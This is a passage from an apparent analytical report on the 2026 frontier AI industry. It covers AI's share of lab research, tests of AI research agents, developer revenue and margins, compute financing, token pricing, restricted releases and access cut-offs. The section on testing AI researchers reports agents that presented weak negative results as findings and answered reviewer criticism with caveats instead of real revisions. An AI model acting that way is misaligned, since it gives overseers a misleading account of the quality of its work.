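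Non-compete clauses stop employees from joining a competitor for a set period. California refuses to enforce almost all of them, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids taking code or documents, but it can't easily stop someone from using what they remember about which experiments failed. British courts will enforce a reasonable clause, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses of up to a year for some staff in London. Chinese law allows up to two years if the employer pays compensation. After a year, much of what a researcher knows will be out of date, because the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks.

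Governments also restrict movement more directly. Press reports in early 2025 said that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Travel limits keep skills in the country, but they may also lead ambitious researchers to leave before the limits apply to them. Since January 2025, American rules have also barred investment in Chinese companies that develop the largest models, which makes it harder for a Chinese start-up to raise the money to outbid a large employer.

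### How much of the work AI does

At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 and more than 90% in September. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

These numbers measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the true gain is that large. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers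 to such surveys.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure research more directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades work on Epoch's scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached level 5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, so outsiders can't check it. The 26% is also a share of the work done, and the remaining 74% may include most of the decisions that matter.

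OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

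### An independent test of AI researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The team took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

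They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to the human authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dismissed them, and wrote up the weak negative results as findings. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

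The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a small sample. Still, the low scores leave little doubt that these two were weak, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Stronger models have come out since, so the result should be read as describing mid-2026.

Agents did far better on a project where they could measure success. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored each method by how much of the stronger model's ability it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and the agents recovered 97% using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

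Together these results suggest that AI has replaced much of the engineering but little of the judgement about what to try and when to give up. Anthropic's hiring fits that pattern. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, and that managers now look for autonomy and judgement. Hiring fewer juniors now may make experienced researchers scarcer later.

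### Who gains from AI help

AI help could spread the skills, because anyone can rent it. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, a search that would normally have taken a person two or three days. OpenAI says attendance has fallen at the sessions where its specialists helped researchers with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. A newcomer that never had such specialists should gain more than OpenAI. Open models give similar help a few months after closed ones do.

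But using AI this heavily is expensive. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000 each. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. A university could not pay this for a whole department, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models. The leading companies can also use their newest models before customers can. Anthropic told investors that the compute it devotes to using Claude internally keeps speeding up its work and strengthens its lead. The mechanism is plausible, though a company selling shares has an incentive to make this claim.

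For now, human attention limits how much the leaders can gain from agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Adding agents helps little if nobody has time to direct them. The leaders still have an advantage, because they employ many of the people who are best at directing agents.

AI help will therefore probably make it easier to build a model as good as last year's and harder to overtake the leaders, much as cheaper training does. If agents also acquire good research judgement, the advantage will shift further towards whoever has the most computing power, because a company could then add researchers by running more copies of a model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If an agent regularly satisfied the original authors, that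 would be strong evidence that this shift had begun.

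## Testing whether selling access can pay for the next model

The chips, experiments and internal AI use that keep the leaders ahead cost more every year. A laboratory can pay for them itself if it earns enough from customers. Otherwise it must keep raising money, and its funders can ask for something in return.

A developer can "make money" in three senses. The first test is whether the price of a request covers the cost of answering it. The second is whether a model earns back its development cost before a better one replaces it. The third is whether the company can pay for its next model, which usually costs more, so a company can pass the first two tests and still fail this one. Anthropic clearly passed the first test in 2026, probably passed the second and came close on the third. OpenAI probably passed the first but depends on outside money to pay for its next model.

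### How developers charge for access

Anthropic mostly charges customers per token, whether they send requests through the API or use a finished product such as Claude Code, its programming agent. The company expects these charges to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

OpenAI built its business on monthly ChatGPT subscriptions. About 100 million people pay, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to the more than one billion who don't pay, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that by August advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue.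 It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that most revenue now comes from business customers.

Developers also sell through cloud companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

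The channels overlap, so adding up their revenues would count some sales twice. For example, an insurer might use Claude Code through its Amazon account and pay by the token. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year use both its developer platform and one of its applications, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

### How far to trust the revenue figures

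A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's was $81 billion on 31 October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). That implies revenue of about $6.75 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If it earns $6.75 billion in each of October, November and December, the year's total will be about $53.5 billion, a third less than the run rate.

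| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | About 15% | −109% |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Where the figures come from | Stock-market filing | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |

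Anthropic's figures are much more reliable, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public and is legally liable for what the document contains. Auditors have checked only the annual accounts, not the quarterly results or the run rate. The annual accounts record revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

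OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one person familiar with what the company told investors. The Information put the quarter's operating loss at $10.9 billion, but the Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion including share-based pay, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. The larger figure is fairer to compare with Anthropic's loss, which also includes share-based pay.

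OpenAI's run rate is disputed too. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. If that figure was one month's revenue multiplied by 12, OpenAI would have made $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion in September alone, which is unlikely.

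The two companies also count cloud sales differently. Anthropic counts the full price customers pay and treats the cloud provider's fee as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, equal to about 17% of its revenue. Taking 17% off its third-quarter revenue would leave about $14 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI.

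Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of how its business is doing. About $94 billion of it reflects the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, those shares are worth more, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

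### Whether a sale covers the cost of serving it

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers:

- gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving) ÷ revenue.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, a gross margin of 85%. Its gross margin a year earlier was 12%. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

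The company uses the same machines for customers and for research, and doesn't disclose how it splits their cost between the two. Even a large error in the estimated split would not change the answer. If half of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributes to research, training and internal use had gone on serving customers, the gross margin would still be 67%.

OpenAI's gross margin is much lower. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts it at 33% in 2025, down from 40%, because inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion. Part of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may come from whether each company counts the computing power used by free users as a cost of serving or as marketing. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the half-year, and including it would lower Anthropic's margin only to about 81%. The effect could be much larger for OpenAI, which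 has a billion free users.

Anthropic's margin may also be temporarily high. The company says customers have wanted more computing power than it could supply, so it has had little reason to cut prices. It earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but about $1.70 in the third, after buying $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed these contracts for most of its return to an operating loss.

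Some of the revenue may come from developers distilling Claude. Asianet Newsable notes that the amended filing gives no figure for this. If the amount is large, Anthropic's new defences will reduce its sales.

### A profit and loss account for one model

A developer profits from a model only after the model's gross profit has covered the cost of developing it. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined whether this happened with GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model for about four months from August 2025. In March 2026 they raised their estimate of the cost of serving GPT-5. The gross margin was about 30%, according to a passage from the article quoted by Hacker News user nl. OpenAI spent more on research and development in the four months before the launch than GPT-5 earned in gross profit during its four months as the main model.

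The effect of time on sale is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose a model brings in $1.5 billion a month, a plausible figure for OpenAI in late 2025, and cost $5 billion to develop, about what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in all of 2024. Its profit is then:

- profit = months on sale × monthly revenue × gross margin − development cost.

| Months on sale | Profit at 30% margin | Profit at 50% margin | Profit at 66% margin |
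|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (seven weeks) | −$4.3 billion | −$3.8 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| 4 | −$3.2 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 8 | −$1.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 12 | $0.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $6.9 billion |

The model breaks even after about 11 months at a 30% margin, seven months at 50% and five months at 66%, the share Anthropic kept after partner fees and marketing.

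The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes hands about every seven weeks. If customers left each time, no model in the table would come close to paying for itself, but in practice they stay longer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the third quarter as a rough patch for Anthropic's models compared with their competitors, yet the company's revenue rose 47% from the quarter before.

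A model's sales often fall because its own developer replaces it. Many customers move to the replacement, which also reuses much of the research, so nl suggests spreading part of GPT-5's development cost over the whole GPT-5 series. This is reasonable, and would make GPT-5's finances look better than they do in an account covering only four months.

The result depends most on which costs count as development. At a 30% margin, the model takes 11 months to recover the full $5 billion, but it would take just over a month if development included only the final training run, at a tenth of that cost. An executive's claim that a company's models are profitable is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it includes the cost of experiments and failed runs.

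### Why profitable models can still lose money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained this with an example. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. The model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company loses $800 million in 2024 because it also spends $1 billion on the next model.

More generally, suppose a model costs C and earns k times that amount, after serving costs, in the following year. In that year the company also develops a model that costs g times as much. Its cash flow for the year is:

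- k × C − g × C = C × (k − g).

The company can therefore fund itself only if k is at least as large as g. In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost (k = 2), but costs rise tenfold each year (g = 10), so the company runs out of cash.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. Its operating costs in 2025, excluding the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, were about $11.1 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.7 billion left from sales after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which was almost enough to cover those 2025 costs. Some of that money came from models it finished in 2026. But Anthropic spent more than that on research and other costs in the same six months, which left an operating loss of $693 million.

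Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year, would just keep up. At 20% a quarter, revenue would only double in a year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports such a slowdown, from quarterly growth of 144% in the spring. The run rate rose 14% in October alone, which is more encouraging.

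OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its adjusted operating margin of −109% means that it spends $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting pay in shares. The margin improved from −150% a quarter earlier, but the loss in dollars grew.

### Cash needs to 2030

OpenAI expects negative cash flow of $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, Dina reports, citing The Information. It also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. A July presentation projected negative cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. That total may now be too low, because the $45 billion is about 80% more than OpenAI previously forecast. All these projections come from press reports. OpenAI also missed its plan for the latest quarter by nearly 20%, according to EconoTimes.

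In early December OpenAI was still trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to decide. At the expected rate of spending, that money would last about six months. The company has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has put off listing its shares until 2027.

Anthropic has far more cash but has promised to spend much more than it has. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion at the end of June. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $79.4 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares to business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

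Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases running to 2045, nearly all for computing power. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at nearly $450 billion. The $900.9 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without a fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

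The cash should easily cover the first year. After that, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Partner fees and marketing take about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so it would need roughly $146 billion a year in sales to pay for this computing power. That is 1.8 times its October run rate. It would need still more to cover salaries and any computing power it has yet to order. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

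That is possible if growth continues at close to its recent rate. But most of the largest contracts are fixed, so Anthropic can't easily cut costs if growth stops. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that misjudging the rate of growth by one year could bankrupt a company that buys this far ahead.

Lenders supply some of the money indirectly. In several deals a separate company borrows, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs much of the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion in October. These loans don't appear as Anthropic's borrowing, but Anthropic depends on them. It warned investors that its suppliers may deliver capacity late, charge more or not deliver at all if they can't get financing themselves, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*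 (2026).

### Cloud companies as investors, suppliers and resellers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own customers and develop competing models. Hindustan Times notes that critics call such arrangements circular, because a cloud company's investment comes back to it as rent.

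The rent Anthropic pays cloud companies is real revenue for them, since Anthropic uses the machines to serve paying customers. But Anthropic relies on the same few companies for computing power, sales and investment, so if one of them fell out with Anthropic, it could make all three harder to get. Amazon and Google can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and could promote their own models to the customers who buy Claude from them.

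In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers' revenue or equity, some rights to be consulted, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack.

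Those terms can loosen as a developer grows. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft took a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In return, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032.

Creative Strategies' *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis* argues that Anthropic is in the stronger bargaining position because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to host Claude. This argument is persuasive while demand for Claude is strong, since a cloud company without it could lose customers to the other two. It would be much weaker if customers came to see several models as interchangeable.

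### Whether competition will push prices down to cost

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* argues that models are becoming a commodity. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen 3.5-35B, a small open-weight model that gets similar scores on some benchmarks. A million input tokens cost $3.00 with Claude and $0.10 with Qwen. The paper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance typically falls 50-fold a year. At that rate, the price falls by almost three-quarters in four months.

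Some buyers are looking for cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that businesses switching was an existential risk for AI companies (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A Capgemini study found that 59% of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to replace Claude with its own models. Five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one would noticeably reduce it.

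Customers also move between closed models. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, which handles companies' expenses. By September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra already had about 13% of the business AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable.

Investors who expect lasting advantages think most of the value will go to whoever is at the frontier. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic, makes this case in Khaleej Times. He has an interest in being right, but Anthropic's accounts support him so far. Its gross margin rose from 12% to 85% in a year, even though open models stayed within months of the frontier. Its existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

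The shortage of computing power is the strongest reason for doubt. If Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, a competitor's low price doesn't force it to lower its own. Much more capacity arrives in 2027, when the two views predict different results. If models are becoming a commodity, margins should fall towards those of companies that host open models, and customers should move old tasks to cheaper models soon after these become good enough. If the advantages last, Anthropic's margin should stay high as its capacity grows, and customers should keep paying for Claude even where a cheaper model would do. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results, so outsiders will be able to check.

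Both views could also be right, but for different tasks. Developers may earn high margins on tasks that only the newest models can do, and very little on everything else. The open-model lag would then determine how long each model has to earn back its cost. With a lag of six months, the model in the example would make a profit at a 66% margin but lose more than $2 billion at 30%.

### Who would gain control if the money ran out

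A laboratory in financial trouble would probably lose its place at the frontier before it lost its independence. If its sales cover the cost of running its existing models, it can cut research and keep selling access to them. That works only until open models catch up, and a company with fixed payments for computing power may not be able to cut spending fast enough.

It could also raise money on worse terms. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves quickly. Selling shares at a low price reduces the existing owners' stakes, but new owners get control only if their shares carry enough votes.

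Investing in Anthropic mostly doesn't give strategic partners control, and Amazon and Google can't vote the founders out however much they invest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, although these generally gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer.

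They could still set conditions for a rescue, such as exclusive rights to sell Claude or a licence to use the weights. An official should read these terms as closely as the list of shareholders, because a company can give up much of its control without selling any voting shares.

In a bankruptcy, creditors come before shareholders, so the founders' votes would count for much less. The companies that own the rented chips could lease them to someone else. The weights, the remaining contracts and perhaps the team would go to a buyer. The few companies that could pay and supply enough computing power are mostly the same hyperscalers, though a government or competition authority could block the sale. Microsoft might not need to buy OpenAI if its right to use the models survived the bankruptcy.

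## Reading the terms on which developers grant access

A customer can lose access to a frontier model even when its developer has plenty of money, because the developer sets the price and decides whom to serve. Prices are the easier of the two to check because developers publish them, but the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task.

### Why AI gets cheaper while bills rise

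Developers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for the tokens it writes, so:

- cost of a task = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price.

The tokens written include the model's reasoning, which the customer may never see.

Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other tests and levels of performance, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, though the fastest falls were too recent to know whether they would last.

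A fall in the price per token overstates the saving if newer models write more tokens per answer, as reasoning models do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the fall was 5.3-fold. That combines a fall of about 3.2-fold from better methods, 1.4-fold from cheaper chips and 1.2-fold from shrinking mark-ups, assuming open models sell at close to cost. For software engineering, the paper had too few models to show that the cost fell at all.

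Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can occur at once. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best results may then concentrate among users with large budgets.

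Redwood Research disputes the more pessimistic reading of such figures. It argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that the leading models still cost roughly 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time. A company replacing paid work can accept the higher cost, though it also has to pay someone to find the failed attempts. A student or a small charity has no salary to save, so it just pays more.

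*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a broader measure, the capability-adjusted price per token across all models on sale. This price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The rate depends on which benchmarks define capability, and list prices leave out private discounts. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of a 13-fold annual fall, because Zhu had token counts from only one summer and data on only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

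Zhu found that the price of a given model falls only about 7% a year after launch. Nearly all the saving comes from new models that offer more for a similar price, so a customer who never switches gets almost none of it. The saving also depends on the model's tier. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend.

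### The same price list for two different jobs

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). It roughly matches the September flagship but is not OpenAI's strongest model. The table compares it with two open models, Amazon's Ergo at its Bedrock price and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its July price.

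The first job is an insurance claim, for which the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 5,000. The second is a programming task that an agent completes in 100 steps. The agent rereads about 100,000 tokens of notes and files at every step, so it reads 10 million tokens in total. It writes 200,000 tokens over the whole task.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One claim | One agent task |
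|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.13 | $22.00 |
| Ergo | $1 / $3 | $0.06 | $10.60 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $0.20 | $33.00 |

The agent task costs about 170 times as much as the claim at the same list price, and most of that cost comes from rereading input. OpenAI charges a discounted $0.10 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored. If 95% of the agent's input qualified, the task would cost about $4 with GPT-6.2 Sol. A buyer comparing suppliers for agents should ask about this discount before comparing list prices.

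Open models are not always cheaper, as the Kimi K3 row shows. Even Ergo could cost more per success on hard work. On Terminal-Bench Science, a demanding test, Ergo scored 21 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68. If those scores were the success rates for the agent task, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra, each success would cost about $50 with Ergo and $32 with GPT-6.2 Sol, before any discount. Both models can probably handle the claim, so Ergo stays cheaper there unless it writes more than six times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Sol.

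### Releasing the strongest versions only to some customers

Paying is no longer enough to get every ability of the newest models. In a restricted release, the developer tests what the model can do with its safeguards off and decides which abilities are too dangerous for general sale. The public gets a version with filters that block requests to use those abilities. An organisation that wants more has to apply, and the developer checks who it is and what it plans to do. If the developer accepts the application, the organisation signs stricter terms, and the developer monitors its requests and can suspend its access.

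Anthropic used the most cautious form of this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind one of that month's jumps in cyber capability. It offered the model only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic split its next generation into two releases. Business Standard reports that Fable 5 has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer abilities switched off and goes only to vetted partners, who accept far stricter limits on how they use it. Anyone can therefore buy a frontier model from Anthropic, but some abilities are reserved for vetted partners.

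OpenAI similarly gave customers and testers different levels of access to a single model. In September, it began offering paying customers a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Google also initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

The developers limit access mainly because they can widen it later but can't undo an attack. They also have commercial reasons. A company short of chips can't serve everyone anyway, and having fewer users gives competitors fewer chances to distil the model.

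The drawback of restricting access is that a private company decides who gets a head start. How much this matters depends on what the chosen organisations do with their access. If a maker of hospital software uses Mythos to find a flaw in its product and releases a fix, every hospital that installs it benefits, including those Anthropic would never have given access. If a bank uses the same access only to protect itself, its smaller competitors stay exposed for longer. The case for restricting access is therefore good for cyber defence through shared software, but much weaker for abilities that mainly give the user a private advantage, such as faster research.

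The protection also weakens as open models catch up. Once an open model has an ability, withholding it from law-abiding customers of a closed model does little to stop attackers. Business Standard doubts more generally that a restricted technology will avoid being leaked or copied. An official reviewing a restricted release should ask whether the developer publishes its criteria, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and when the developer will reconsider the restriction.

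### Other ways to lose access

Developers also exclude customers by location and ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by companies based in a banned region. A firm in Singapore can therefore lose access to Claude if companies based in China buy more than half of it.

Both companies forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. This rule becomes harder to apply as laboratories move into more markets, because a customer can become a competitor without changing what it does. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning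 to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice.

Chip shortages can reduce access without ending it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers to its programming tool in 2025. Large customers can sometimes negotiate reserved capacity, so rationing affects small customers more.

Customers most commonly lose access to a model because the developer retires it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. GPT-5 will have been on sale for 16 months. Software that still calls it will get an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same day.

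Retiring a model can also raise the price. At OpenAI's list prices, processing the insurance claim costs 2 cents with GPT-5 mini and 6.5 cents with GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. An even smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, would do it for less than a cent. Before the deadline, the insurer has to test whether Luna is accurate enough.

Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. From 1 December, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change. This is convenient for a casual user, but an insurer that has checked its claims tool for errors and bias on one particular model would be safer with an error message than an unannounced substitute. Amazon and Google also set their own schedules for retiring Claude,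 so customers who buy it through either company need that company's dates.

### What happened to Cursor

Cursor, the programming tool whose maker built Composer 2 on an open Chinese model, also resells closed models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

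OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a personal and commercial dispute with Musk, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

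OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but said it would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra came out less than a week later, so Cursor's customers faced going without direct access to the newest model long before the deadline for the old ones.

Cursor could have survived losing OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that they served only about 5% of its traffic, though he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, because it rents much of its computing power from the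 company.

Customers could also have connected Cursor to OpenAI with their own API keys, at standard prices. This would not have restored every feature, because several work only with models that Cursor supplies (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

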